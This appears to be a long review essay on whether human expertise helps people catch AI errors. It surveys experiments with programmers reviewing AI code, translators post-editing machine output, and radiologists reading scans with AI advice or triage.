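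The experiment had 86 Python programmers, about two thirds of them professional developers. Each saw ten short functions. For each function, GPT-3.5-turbo or GPT-4, both older OpenAI models, had generated an assertion about its result. Participants could assume the function was correct and had to judge whether the assertion was. Half the assertions were wrong. Participants caught 49.0% of the wrong assertions and accepted 73.9% of the correct ones, a false alarm rate of about 26%. This gives a *d′* of about 0.6, which is only modestly better than guessing.

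The worst case involved a function that returns the elements two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. The faulty assertion looks sensible but fails when the first list contains a duplicate. Only 10% of participants who saw it recognised that it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw the correct version accepted it. The faulty assertion misses an edge case, which is one of the ordinary errors that Gao and colleagues' respondents found hard to diagnose.

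Kaufman and colleagues found no evidence that programming experience, Python skill, practice in writing assertions or use of language models predicted accuracy, but they don't say how large an effect they could have ruled out. Most participants had between one and ten years of experience, so the experiment provides little evidence about very senior people.

There are several possible reasons why skill mattered in one experiment and not in the other. The first result may have been luck, given how few beginners and advanced programmers the experiment included. Checking a logical statement may also be a narrow skill that ordinary programming doesn't train, which would make it an example of Kahneman and Klein's "fractionated" expertise. The settings differed as well. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants spent several minutes on each task and could try things out in an editor, whereas people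 judged the assertions in an online survey and took about two minutes or less over each. If skill shows mainly in the choice of tests, a task done mostly by reading would hide it. This last explanation seems the most useful to test, since a company could act on it by giving its experienced reviewers time and a place to run the code.

Ten more programmers talked through their reasoning while they judged five assertions each by reading alone. They made 11 mistakes in 50 judgements. Seven of those mistakes were among the 12 judgements in which they relied at least partly on a feeling that the assertion was right or wrong. They did better when they could match each part of the assertion to a part of the description and notice that a part was missing.

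Some assertions came with a comment in plain English, but overall the comments made no difference to accuracy. Participants did worse when the comment left out part of what the assertion required than when it matched exactly. They were also more confident with these incomplete comments than with no comment (4.25 against 3.99 out of 5). A reviewer who can't quite follow a piece of AI code will naturally ask the AI to explain it, and this result suggests that the explanation may make her more confident without improving her judgment.

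### Careful reading

Experienced programmers say they read AI code more carefully than less experienced ones do. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 116 developers in Bangladesh who use AI coding assistants. In the groups with up to seven years of experience, only about 10% to 13% said they thoroughly read every line of AI code before running it, compared with 50% of those with 8 to 15 years and 53% of those with more than 15 years. The two most experienced groups contained only 26 and 15 people, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the increase is large.

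Developers who said they read code carefully also reported accepting fewer AI changes that later turned out to have a bug. However, both answers were self-reported, and developers who think of themselves as careful may answer both questions accordingly. Nobody measured how many bugs the careful readers caught. Latif and colleagues also watched 14 developers build an application with AI and asked them to explain or change part of it. Whether the developers understood the code depended on whether they had written it themselves or it followed conventions their team shared, rather than on their seniority.

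People's accounts of how carefully they review code may be unreliable. Many practitioners in Khojah and colleagues' experiment said in interviews that they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly. Eye tracking showed that they did look at it for longer, and on one 25-line section the label added about 15 seconds, or 60%. But they didn't read it in finer detail. The jumps their eyes made from one point to the next, which are shorter when someone reads line by line than when they skim, stayed the same length.

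Eye jumps are a rough proxy for mental effort, since a person can think harder without moving her eyes differently. The practitioners averaged seven years in the industry, but the statistical model did not include experience, so it can't show whether the senior ones used the extra time better. A policy of being "extra careful" with AI code may well make reviews longer without changing anything else. Companies that want code reviewed differently will probably have to specify how.

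### Knowing about security and asking for it

Security flaws are hard for a reviewer to catch because the code usually works. A web page that lets any visitor edit any profile will pass every test in which people edit their own profiles. The requirements often don't mention security, so the reviewer has to bring it up herself.

In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional developers about security, then watched 14 of them do a programming task with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants chose whether to add a feature, start a new project or fix a bug. No task description mentioned security, though each task raised a security problem.

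Two of the 14 developers caught a security flaw. The first was adding a page for updating user profiles and saw that the AI's code took the user's identity from the request itself, so anyone could send another person's ID and change that person's profile. The second was fixing a program that mixed up files when several people uploaded at once. After the fix, he asked the AI whether any security concerns remained, and it said attackers could flood the server with requests, which he admitted he hadn't thought of. Both developers ended up with safer code, but only the first recognised the flaw without the AI pointing it out.

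The participants had discussed security in interviews minutes earlier, and several had named specific kinds of attack, but none of the 14 asked for anything related to security in their first instruction to the AI. (One passage of the paper says 12 of the 14 did not.) Bappy and colleagues call this the "prompting gap". People who write code by hand may deal with security as they go, because they have to decide where the user's identity comes from. An AI assistant makes that decision before they see the code. They still know about security, but they don't have to use that knowledge until the review, and most of the participants did not use it then either.

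The research setting may exaggerate this. One participant said he was satisfied with the code for the purposes of the study but wouldn't have been in his actual job. But others described similar habits outside the study, including one who said he becomes "lazy with AI tools" and stops reading line by line.

Bappy and colleagues also compared developers by when they started work: "pre-AI" (before 2022), "AI-era" (2022 or 2023), and "AI-native" (later). One of the two developers who caught a flaw was pre-AI and the other was AI-era. The researchers conclude that a developer's group did not reliably predict security performance, and they consider this null result informative.

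The study isn't very informative, for two reasons. First, some developers may be in the wrong group. Recruitment ran from November 2025 to January 2026, so anyone who started work before 2022 should have had almost four years of experience. But three of the six pre-AI developers list only two or three years, including the one who caught a flaw. They may have taken a break or counted only their current kind of work, but the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. If the listed years are right and these three belong with the AI-era developers, both catches came from the AI-era group. Second, nobody in the study had more than five years of experience, so it didn't include the senior engineers companies usually mean when they ask for an experienced reviewer.

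With only 14 participants and two catches between them, the study could hardly have reached any other conclusion. Even if both catches had come from the six pre-AI developers, the most favourable result possible for pre-AI expertise, that would happen by chance about one time in six if group made no difference. The participants also worked on different tasks with different flaws. The study provides good evidence that people who know about security often fail to ask for it, but almost none on whether learning to program before AI makes someone a better reviewer.

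*The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, although its participants wrote code rather than reviewing it. The researchers recruited 159 freelance developers through Upwork and had them work without AI, with the free version of Google's Gemini or with the paid version. Everyone built part of a website where users can register, log in and manage a list of links, and was told to pay attention to security. Each program earned a point for each of five common weaknesses it avoided, such as storing passwords unsafely.

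The scores were low in every group, even though participants had been told to think about security. Among the 138 programs that worked, the average was 1.81 out of 5 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini, and the differences between groups were not statistically significant. More than nine in ten programs were open to cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious page makes a logged-in user's browser send a request the user did not intend.

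Programming experience helped a little. The odds of avoiding a given weakness rose by 23% (an odds ratio of 1.23) for each standard deviation of experience, which was about five years. One sentence in the paper gives the odds ratio as 1.43, but the results table and another sentence give 1.23, so 1.23 is the better figure to use. With that much more experience, a typical participant would avoid about 46% of the weaknesses instead of 41%. The plausible range for the odds ratio is 1.05 to 1.45, so the effect is probably both real and modest.

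Security experience did not clearly help. Its odds ratio of 0.77 points towards slightly worse code, but the range of 0.55 to 1.10 is also consistent with no effect. The measure was crude because it grouped anyone who had taken a security course or dabbled in their spare time with people who worked for security companies. The result therefore does not show that security specialists are no better at this.

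Without AI, developers with and without security experience averaged almost the same score (1.81 and 1.80). With paid Gemini, those without security experience averaged 2.68 and those with it 2.00. Jost and colleagues suggest that people who knew less may have relied on Gemini more heavily or asked it more about security. If so, this would reverse the prompting gap, since people who know they lack expertise may be more likely to ask for help. But these groups contained only 19 and 31 people, so the averages are fragile, and the researchers did not observe anyone's prompts.

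Some participants worked without AI, so Jost and colleagues could have tested whether programming experience matters less when people use AI. That test requires an interaction term, which lets the effect of experience differ between the groups, but their statistical model doesn't include one. The figure of 1.23 is therefore an average over people with and without AI, and we can't tell from it whether the advantage of experience stayed the same, shrank or grew when people used AI.

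### When the AI suggests the fix

A small debugging experiment does split the results this way. In *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?*, Huang, Mustafin and colleagues (2025) gave 25 programmers up to two hours to repair nine faulty programs in the Eiffel language. Ten could consult GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and 15 had no AI. Everyone had a program prover, a tool that checks mathematically whether code meets its written specification.

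Novices (people with less than about five years of programming experience) solved clearly more problems with the AI than without it. Experienced programmers solved fewer with it, though the difference was smaller. The AI therefore narrowed the gap between the two groups, partly by helping novices and partly by hindering experienced programmers. Nobody using the AI solved the hardest problem, and some participants got stuck in what Huang and colleagues call a "hallucination loop", in which the AI proposed a plausible fix, the prover rejected it, and the programmer asked the AI for another.

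Experienced programmers also used the AI differently, sending about five prompts each, while the novices sent about 25 and accepted far more of its output. People with long practice in Eiffel itself may have gained the most from the AI, perhaps because they could quickly tell which suggestions were worth trying. If so, their earlier expertise carried over well. But dividing ten people by experience leaves only a handful in each group, and the researchers sensibly ran no statistical tests.

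Unlike an ordinary code review, this experiment used a prover that immediately showed when a fix was wrong, so bad advice wasted people's time but was unlikely to go undetected. Most reviewers have only tests, which code with a silent defect will pass. A novice who solves many problems with an AI and a prover has not shown that she could spot a wrong fix without the prover. Where AI brings juniors' output closer to that of seniors, output becomes a poor guide to who should review, and a team would do better to plant a few defects and see who finds them.

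## Correcting machine translation

A translator can't test a doubtful sentence by running it, as a programmer can with code, so she has to compare the machine's version with the source text and rely on her own knowledge of the two languages.

To post-edit a sentence, a translator compares the machine translation with the source and looks for anything missing, added or changed in meaning. She also reads the translation on its own to check for errors in grammar or terminology and for awkward phrasing. When something looks wrong, she decides whether it needs an edit and, if so, makes it without damaging the rest of the sentence.

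How much a post-editor should change depends on the job. In light post-editing, the client wants the meaning right and cares little about style, while full post-editing should produce a publishable text. Even full post-editing calls for restraint. Stasimioti and Sosoni (2021), in *Investigating post-editing*, told translators to keep as much of the machine's text as possible, to correct mistranslations, wrong terms and bad grammar, and to make no stylistic changes. A post-editor can therefore fail by leaving an error in, replacing it with another error, or rewriting something that was fine.

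Suppose a French lease contains the sentence *Le locataire doit prévenir le propriétaire au plus tard le 1er mars*, meaning the tenant must notify the landlord by 1 March at the latest. One system produces "The tenant must to notify the landlord at the latest the 1 March." Another produces "The tenant must notify the landlord no earlier than 1 March." Anyone who reads English will notice that the first version is wrong, and can fix it with hardly any French because the meaning has survived. The second version is perfect English but turns the latest date for giving notice into the earliest. Since nothing in the English looks wrong, a translator will find that error only by comparing the sentence with the French.

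### From broken grammar to fluent mistakes

Over roughly a decade, machine translation errors have shifted from the first kind towards the second. Older *phrase-based* systems translated a sentence in short chunks and joined the results, and the joins were often noticeable. *Neural* systems, which Google introduced in 2016, translate the sentence as a whole, and their output reads much more naturally. General-purpose language models such as GPT and Claude now translate too. Translators' training has changed more slowly than the software, so similar translators have encountered different kinds of error, which creates a rough natural experiment.

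Daems and colleagues (2017), in *Identifying the Machine Translation Error Types with the Greatest Impact*, annotated the errors in Google's phrase-based Dutch translations of eight English newspaper passages from January 2014. They found at least one error in 60 of the 63 sentences. A reader could find 201 of the errors from the Dutch text alone, and only 86 required a comparison with the English. Grammar and syntax errors were the largest category.

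Grammar errors, which used to be easy to spot, are now rare, at least in major languages. For *Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026), professional translators marked the errors in 600 Russian translations of English passages, most of them produced by AI systems, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. About 3% of the marked errors were in grammar, 22% were mistranslations, and more than half were classed as "fluency", which here mostly means unnatural phrasing. The languages and categories differ from those in the Dutch study, so the percentages are only roughly comparable.

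In *The impact of Google Neural Machine Translation on Post-editing by student translators*, Yamada (2019) tested how the change from phrase-based to neural translation affected post-editors. In 2014 he had asked 43 Japanese students to correct a phrase-based translation of a 486-word English text about Steve Jobs. He later gave a neural translation of the same text to 28 students with a similar level of English.

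| | Phrase-based output | Neural output |
|---|---|---|
| Major errors in the machine's text | 31 | 10 |
| Average number corrected | 24.1 (78%) | 6.8 (68%) |
| Average number left in | 6.9 | 3.2 |

The students with neural output caught a smaller share of the errors but handed in better translations, because the output had fewer errors to begin with. Yamada attributes the lower share to neural errors resembling human ones. Distorted meaning was the most common error both in the neural output and in these students' own translations. A student who would have misread a sentence herself is less likely to notice a mistranslation of it.

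In one example, Gil Amelio, then head of Apple, "turned to NeXT Computer". The machine translated this into Japanese as if he had changed jobs and moved to NeXT. That sentence accounted for 38% of all the errors the students left in, yet they edited it less than the average sentence. Another sentence credited Jobs as an executive producer of *Toy Story*, which the machine translated as his having "become a member". The students noticed a problem here and edited more than usual, but some changed the phrase to "invested money", which is also wrong.

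These two sentences produced about half of the remaining errors, and they had also been the two worst in 2014. This suggests a simpler explanation for much of the drop. The neural system removed many errors that students could easily fix and kept some that they had never been good at fixing. If so, a reviewer's catch rate can fall when the machine improves, even if her skill stays the same and she is just as attentive. (The low-prevalence effect would then lower it further.)

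The drop itself is uncertain. The two groups came from different universities, the neural text had only ten major errors, and Yamada describes the difference in correction rates as not significant in his conclusion, although he treats it as real in his abstract. He also didn't test any professionals.

### Experienced translators and novices

Daems and colleagues had 13 professional translators, all but one with at least five years of full-time experience, and 10 master's students edit the 2014 machine translation output, and recorded their keystrokes and eye movements. Experience mattered less than they expected. Worse output slowed both groups down, and the main overall difference was that students spent more of their time pausing.

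Students and professionals did differ on certain errors of meaning. The more of these a sentence contained, the longer the students' eyes rested on each point, while the professionals' eye movements hardly changed. Daems and colleagues suggest that finding and fixing such errors is routine for professionals. But the recordings would look much the same if the professionals had noticed fewer of the errors. The study measured effort rather than errors caught, so it can't separate the two explanations.

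In March 2018, Stasimioti and Sosoni gave neural machine translations from English into Greek to ten translators with more than five years of experience and ten with three years or less. Everyone edited the same two texts of about 140 words, without dictionaries or internet access. Another professional translator then judged the edits word by word, and the researchers counted the errors.

| Average per text | Experienced | Novice |
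|---|---|---|
| Necessary edits, done correctly | 26 | 17 |
| Necessary edits, done wrongly | 3 | 5 |
| Errors left in | 11 | 17 |
| Needless edits, result still correct | 8 | 4 |
| Needless edits that added an error | 3 | 4 |

(The chapter's text gives slightly different figures for the novices: 18 errors left in and 5 needless edits.)

According to the percentages behind this table, the experienced translators correctly fixed about 64% of what needed fixing and the novices about 42%. The experienced translators also changed more text that was already right, about 10% compared with 8%. Counting those changes as false alarms gives a *d′* of roughly 1.6 for the experienced translators and 1.2 for the novices. This suggests that the experienced translators were better at telling what needed an edit, and that their lead didn't come merely from editing more.

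This is fairly good evidence that experienced people were the better choice for correcting neural output, but it doesn't separate experience in translating from experience in post-editing. Nine of the ten experienced translators had worked as post-editors for at least a year, while none of the novices had. The error counts also come from one judge, and an error that spans several words counts several times.

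Experience in translation is only one kind of relevant expertise. Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, compared it with knowledge of the subject. Sixteen researchers in natural language processing (the branch of computing that deals with human language) and four people from the translation field edited French machine translations of English research abstracts. The translation group was a mix of translators, linguists, students and teachers. The translations came from three neural systems.

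On the 24 abstracts that both groups edited, the researchers correctly fixed 255 of 353 errors (72%) and the translation group fixed 194 of 358 (54%). The translation group left 131 errors untouched, nearly twice as many as the researchers (68). Terminology seems to explain part of the gap, since the researchers' finished texts averaged 1.6 terminology errors and the translation group's averaged 2.6. A wrong technical term can be an ordinary French word that fits the sentence, so someone outside the field has little reason to suspect it. But the translation group's texts stayed closer to the meaning of the source, while the researchers more often left something out or translated too literally.

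The comparison favours the researchers, because Minder and colleagues encouraged them to edit their own papers, and an author knows what an abstract means before reading the translation. Four translators are also too few to represent the profession, and every critical error in their edited texts came from one text by one of them. Even so, a company with technical documents to check may want a specialist to read the terms, because an excellent translator may be a novice in the subject.

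Nobody in these experiments revised human translations, so the experiments don't show how much of the experts' usual lead carries over to correcting machine translation. Stasimioti and Sosoni cite a 2019 experiment by Schaeffer and colleagues in which students revising human translations from English into German corrected significantly fewer errors than professionals and took longer. Professionals therefore seem to be better at correcting both human and machine translations, but the texts, languages and errors all differed, so the sizes of the two leads can't be meaningfully compared.

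### Needless edits

Studies consistently find that experienced translators make more edits than less experienced ones. Daems and colleagues cite a 2010 study by de Almeida and O'Brien in which more experienced translators worked faster and made more of the essential changes, but also made more changes based only on preference. In Stasimioti and Sosoni's study, the experienced group also typed more than the novices (453 keystrokes per text versus 318) but finished sooner (7.2 minutes versus 8.8).

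Attitude may play a part. One of the experienced translators called machine translation a "necessary evil", and most of the others focused on its flaws or on what it would need to be useful. Most novices were enthusiastic. Translators who distrust machine translation will probably rewrite more of it. But people who have spent years writing their own translations also have stronger views on how a sentence should sound, and the experiment can't separate this effect from that of distrust.

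Whether replacing correct wording with other correct wording is a waste depends on what the client needs. In an internal manual, a smoother phrase costs money and brings a small risk of a new error, but in a novel it may be the reason for hiring a translator. The researchers in Minder and colleagues' study made 99 such edits, making them about twice as often as the translation group. But they were told to make the text acceptable for a French journal, and many were editing their own work, so it would be harsh to call those edits needless.

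Professional translators disagree about what counts as an error. Carl and Toledo Báez (2019), in *Machine translation errors and the translation process*, asked eight of them to mark the errors in Spanish machine translations of six short texts. One marked 40 errors and another 156. A judge who saw as few errors as the first would call many of the second translator's edits needless, so any measure of over-editing depends partly on who is judging.

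A manager can't learn much from how many edits a translator makes, because few edits may mean either that the machine did well or that the translator missed errors. The students in Yamada's study made fewer changes than usual to the sentence where they left the most errors.

### Professional and crowd judgements

Researchers who rank translation systems need people to judge the output. Professionals are expensive, so researchers have often used cheaper raters, such as bilingual crowd workers, which makes it possible to compare the two groups.

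In 2018 Microsoft researchers announced that their Chinese–English system had matched human translators on news, based on ratings from bilingual crowd workers. Two other teams had professional translators evaluate the same material. Läubli and colleagues found that professionals preferred the human translations more strongly when they read whole documents than when they read single sentences. Toral and colleagues found that professionals agreed with each other more than non-experts did, and were better at telling human translations from machine ones.

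Freitag and colleagues followed in 2021 with a much larger study in which professionals marked individual errors with the surrounding text in view. According to *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026), the professionals' marks ranked systems substantially differently from older crowd scores. Even these professionals agreed only moderately, with agreement of 0.58 for English–German and 0.41 for Chinese–English, where 1 would be perfect, according to *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023).

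Those systems are now old, but a gap also appeared with the language models of 2024. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2025), 13 professional translators marked errors in Russian translations of English texts, one by a human translator and seven by AI systems. Russian speakers with advanced English, who weren't required to have a translation degree or experience, did similar work. The researchers also had marks from the raters who judged these translations for WMT, a yearly machine translation competition.

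| | Errors marked per passage | Median time per passage |
|---|---|---|
| Professional translators | 4.66 | 6.3 minutes |
| Bilingual raters | 3.34 | 2.5 minutes |
| Competition raters | 0.65 | 34 seconds |

The largest jump is between the competition raters and the bilingual raters, though both groups followed nearly the same instructions. Careful selection and enough time apparently mattered more than being a professional translator. The professionals marked more than the bilinguals, but they also took more than twice as long and used a more detailed marking scheme.

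A comparison that the researchers don't draw out comes closer to the question of carry-over. They converted each group's marks into penalty points, with five for a major error and one for a minor error. These are the average penalties for the human translation and four of the AI systems:

| Translation | Bilingual raters | Professional translators |
|---|---|---|
| Human translator | 10.01 | 9.38 |
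| Claude 3.5 | 7.56 | 9.27 |
| Dubformer | 7.60 | 8.21 |
| Tower (by Unbabel) | 10.09 | 10.99 |
| Yandex Translate | 9.93 | 11.15 |

The bilinguals were more lenient than the professionals with all four AI systems but stricter with the human translator. Being less thorough can't fully explain this, because it should have lowered their penalties for the human translator too. They may have mistaken some of the human translator's freer choices for errors. The professionals were stricter than the bilinguals only with the AI output, which is the opposite of what one would expect if their skill were limited to human translation.

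This evidence is only suggestive. There was no answer key, so a higher penalty could reflect better error detection or stricter judging, and the comparison included only one human translation. The professionals also rated that translation best for fluency but below Claude 3.5 and Dubformer for accuracy, so their preference for human work was largely about how it read.

*Beyond Prompts* is a fairer test of the two groups, because both followed the same marking scheme. It used two professionals' marks as the answer key and scored everyone else against them. A third professional found 65% of the serious errors in the key, bilingual raters found 56% and competition raters 27%. Professionals took a median of 14 minutes per passage, compared with 5 for the bilinguals, and their work cost about seven and a half times as much. Some of the professionals' lead over the bilinguals may not be skill,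 because anyone who shares the habits of the professionals who made the key will score better against it.

The bilinguals who found 56% of the errors saw two translations of the same passage. Those who saw one translation at a time found 50%. When two fluent translations differ on a date or a verb, at least one is probably wrong, which gives the reader a reason to check the source. Adding a second machine translation costs very little and could help a less experienced post-editor.

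A third professional still missed about one in three of the serious errors that a colleague had marked, and more than half of all errors. Some of the missed errors were surely matters of taste, but one expert can clearly approve a translation in which another would find errors.

AI systems can now do this kind of marking about as well as professionals. A combination of Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 82% of the serious errors in the professionals' key. Its share of unmatched marks was about the same as a professional's, and it cost roughly a twenty-eighth as much. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), most models likewise agreed with people on the number of major errors at least as well as people agreed with each other. A company that hires a professional to find errors in ordinary text should therefore ask what she adds to an AI check.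 She may add the ability to fix the errors and knowledge of what the client needs.

### Is post-editing a separate skill?

According to Yamada, the international standard for post-editing services requires the same skills as the standard for translation, plus a general knowledge of machine translation and its common errors. By that standard, post-editing is only partly a separate skill. If it were entirely separate, years of translating would be poor preparation for it.

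Yamada's 2014 results fit that view. Students with poor grades in translation were also poor post-editors, but those with good grades did not always post-edit well, so translation skill seemed necessary but not sufficient. After the experiment with neural machine translation, he concluded that post-editing had moved even closer to ordinary translation, because the remaining errors were errors of meaning.

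*A longitudinal investigation of translation trainees' translation and post-editing competence development I* (Lesznyák, 2026) followed trainees through a translation course. One group translated texts from scratch and the other post-edited machine translations. At the start, when none of them had any experience, the translators averaged 27.1 errors in a 127-word text and the post-editors 22.2. By the end, both groups had improved in most respects. The post-editors improved more, although they had received no specific training in post-editing.

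This study is the most direct evidence that learning to translate helps people check machine translation, but most of the post-editors' gain came from a drop in fluency errors, which a reader can often see without the source. Their accuracy errors fell too, but not significantly, and their terminology errors rose. Lesznyák suspects that students relied on poor online dictionaries and that nobody had warned them about the machine's weakness with terms. So ordinary translation training may have helped least with the errors that are hardest to see. The study had no group trained in post-editing, so it can't show whether such training would have worked better.

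As with programmers who use AI, a good finished translation is weak evidence that a post-editor can check the machine's work. At the end of the course, the students who translated from scratch made 8.3 accuracy errors on average. The post-editors had made fewer before their first lesson (7.2 or 7.9, depending on the passage of the book), because they started from a machine translation.

Lesznyák found that trainees who couldn't decide whether the machine's version was acceptable did worse. She recommends practice in assessing machine output, and thinks more translating from scratch might also help, because people learn what an acceptable translation is by producing their own. If she is right, courses that replace translation with post-editing could weaken trainees' ability to judge whether a translation is acceptable, which post-editing requires.

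Post-editors now also have to choose which machine translation to correct. In *Evaluative Judgement in Teaching AI-based Translation* (2026), students compared output from DeepL, ChatGPT and Gemini, and usually picked the version that seemed safest and quickest to revise instead of the one they thought best. This is sensible when the errors are visible, but students won't count the work of fixing a fluent mistranslation they haven't noticed, so they may favour the text whose errors are hardest to spot.

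Knowing a machine's typical errors helps, but that knowledge goes out of date. A post-editor who learned on Yamada's phrase-based text would have looked for untranslated words, wrong particles and broken syntax. The neural version of the same text had far fewer of these errors. Its worst error was to mistranslate "turned to" as a man changing jobs, in a sentence that read naturally in Japanese. To catch it, she would have needed to know what "turned to" means and compare the sentence with the English.

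## Reading medical images with AI advice and AI triage

Radiology ought to be one of the easier fields for an expert to catch AI errors in. Unlike a reviewer who sees only an AI system's answer, a radiologist can check the answer against the image, much as a translator can check a translation against the source text.

Hospitals use AI on medical images in two main ways. With *AI advice*, the radiologist still reads the scan and makes the decision, but also sees the program's output, such as a mark around a suspicious spot, a risk score or a suggested diagnosis. With *AI triage*, the program scores the scans before anyone reads them, and the scores determine which ones a person reads first, reads twice or reads quickly. Breast screening programmes sometimes combine the two.

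A radiologist can dismiss an AI's false alarm after looking at the spot it marked, but to find a disease the AI missed, she has to search the scan as thoroughly as she would have without AI. Triage adds to the risk of missing disease because she may spend less time on a scan that the AI gave a low score.

### When the suggestion is wrong

Dratsch and colleagues, whose study shaped much of the later debate, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated the AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the program, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

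| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years of practice, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, a news report from the Radiological Society of North America. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, this group was right more than twice as often as the inexperienced group, but still got more than half of the ratings wrong.

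The gap in accuracy between the most and least experienced radiologists was under 3 points when the AI's suggestions were right and almost 26 points when they were wrong. A hospital with a fairly reliable AI program could easily overlook the larger gap. If the suggestions were wrong in 1 of every 20 cases, and the radiologists' accuracy with right and wrong suggestions stayed the same, the least experienced would be right about 77% of the time overall and the most experienced about 80%.

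Without an unaided baseline, the figures don't show how much harm the wrong suggestions did. Experienced radiologists were 82% accurate with correct suggestions and 45.5% accurate with wrong ones. News reports and reviews tend to describe this as a fall in accuracy, but the correct suggestions probably raised the 82% figure. All three groups rated the same 12 mammograms with the same wrong suggestions, and the very experienced group clearly did better. Without that baseline, though, it's unclear whether they resisted the advice better or were simply better at reading those mammograms.

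One result more directly suggests that experienced radiologists are better at resisting wrong advice. When the suggested rating was too high, inexperienced radiologists leaned towards it more than the others did. They averaged 4.0 on the researchers' measure of bias, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced radiologists and 1.2 for very experienced ones.

AI advice may not influence physicians more than human advice does. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, but some were told it came from an AI system and others were told it came from a human expert. Accuracy fell by a similar amount in both groups. A radiologist's habits in weighing a colleague's opinion, both good and bad, may therefore largely carry over to AI advice.

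### Dismissing false alarms

Kim and colleagues did have a baseline and used real commercial software. Nine readers checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are weak bulges in an artery. Three were radiology residents with a year or less of neuroradiology experience, three were qualified radiologists, and three were qualified neuroradiologists. Half the scans contained at least one false alarm, where the software had marked something harmless, such as a loop in a blood vessel. With the software on, readers looked at its marks before the original images.

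At the places where the software raised false alarms, the residents were certain that there was no aneurysm in 19 of 30 readings without the software and 7 of 30 with it. The qualified radiologists went from 18 to 14, a change small enough to be chance, and the neuroradiologists stayed at 19. The false alarms also led the residents to recommend 21 follow-up MRI scans instead of 9, while the neuroradiologists recommended slightly fewer than without the software.

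The software helped the residents too, as the results for all 20 scans show.

| Readers | Aneurysms found, without and with AI | Patients correctly cleared, without and with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 69%, 100% | 81%, 66% |
| Qualified radiologists | 97%, 97% | 70%, 79% |
| Neuroradiologists | 94%, 97% | 88%, 94% |

Without AI, the neuroradiologists led the residents by 25 points in finding aneurysms and by 7 points in clearing healthy patients. With AI, their lead in finding aneurysms disappeared, but their lead in clearing healthy patients grew to 28 points. The software now did much of the searching, so their experience mattered mostly for rejecting its mistakes. However, the groups were tiny, and the residents' drop in correctly cleared patients was not statistically significant.

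Rejecting false alarms is a large part of the job when a disease is rare. Kim and colleagues consider a program that detects 91.2% of aneurysms and correctly clears 83.5% of healthy people. About 2% of people have an aneurysm, so only about one in ten of the patients it flags would have one. (Kim and colleagues report one in nine, but their inputs give one in ten.) A hospital that gives such a program to its most junior staff may find more aneurysms, but it will also order many unnecessary scans.

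### Trainees and qualified staff

Experience also protected people in a study of radiology residents, and more completely. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) compared ten residents in their first three years of training with ten in their fourth or fifth year, all of whom had completed a rotation in breast radiology. Each resident read 15 invented case reports that included an AI estimate of cancer risk. The estimate agreed with expert opinion in some cases, and the researchers made it clearly wrong in others.

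When the estimate was wrong, the share of correct decisions about what to do next fell from 77.3% to 45.3% among early-stage residents, but only from 90.7% to 89.3% among advanced residents.

The study compared different residents at different stages of training, not the same residents before and after a rotation. The advanced group also had more years of general radiology, so the rotation itself may not explain the difference. The wrong estimates were typically about 41 percentage points from those that matched expert opinion. Someone who knows the field should find it fairly easy to reject a low estimate attached to a description of a probable cancer. A subtler error might have fooled the advanced residents too.

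In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) tested 40 qualified radiographers (the staff who take X-rays) and 54 students. Participants looked for abnormalities such as fractures on X-rays of arms and hands, first alone and then with feedback from an AI program. The researchers knew that the program worked poorly on hospital images, and it was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations.

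Incorrect feedback from the program lowered accuracy by 9.6 points for students and 4.3 for radiographers, while correct feedback raised it by 13.0 points for students and 14.7 for radiographers. The radiographers gained at least as much from good advice and lost less from bad advice. This is consistent with their expertise helping them tell the two apart.

The evidence for that is weak. Each person saw only three examinations, chosen at random, and the two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly under any condition. Participants gave their first answers image by image but their final answer for the whole examination, so part of the change could come from seeing more views of the same injury. Many took the test on a phone.

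In Dratsch and colleagues' study, the cases with wrong suggestions may have been harder than the rest. Rainey and colleagues' experiment eases this concern somewhat, because people working alone did better on the cases the AI got wrong. Radiographers were right 68.6% of the time on those cases and 50.5% of the time on the ones the AI got right. Cases that are hard for AI aren't necessarily hard for people, so a human check can be useful.

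### When the AI misses a cancer

The most worrying result for experienced readers concerns cancers that an AI program failed to mark. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eye movements of ten readers from the British breast screening programme as they read 60 mammograms without AI, then read the same ones six weeks later with a commercial program. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience, so most had learned the job long before programs like this were in common use. Such skill may not last, since a study of colonoscopy suggests that clinicians' unaided performance can decline once they work with AI.

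The test included 14 cancers that the program missed. The median reader found 71% of these without AI and 39% with it. Readers also made fewer eye fixations per second on these mammograms with AI, 0.44 instead of 0.47. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers' explanation that readers searched less when the AI did not highlight the right area. That is plausible, but a 6% drop in fixations seems small next to a drop of nearly half in cancers found, so changes in how readers judged what they saw may also matter.

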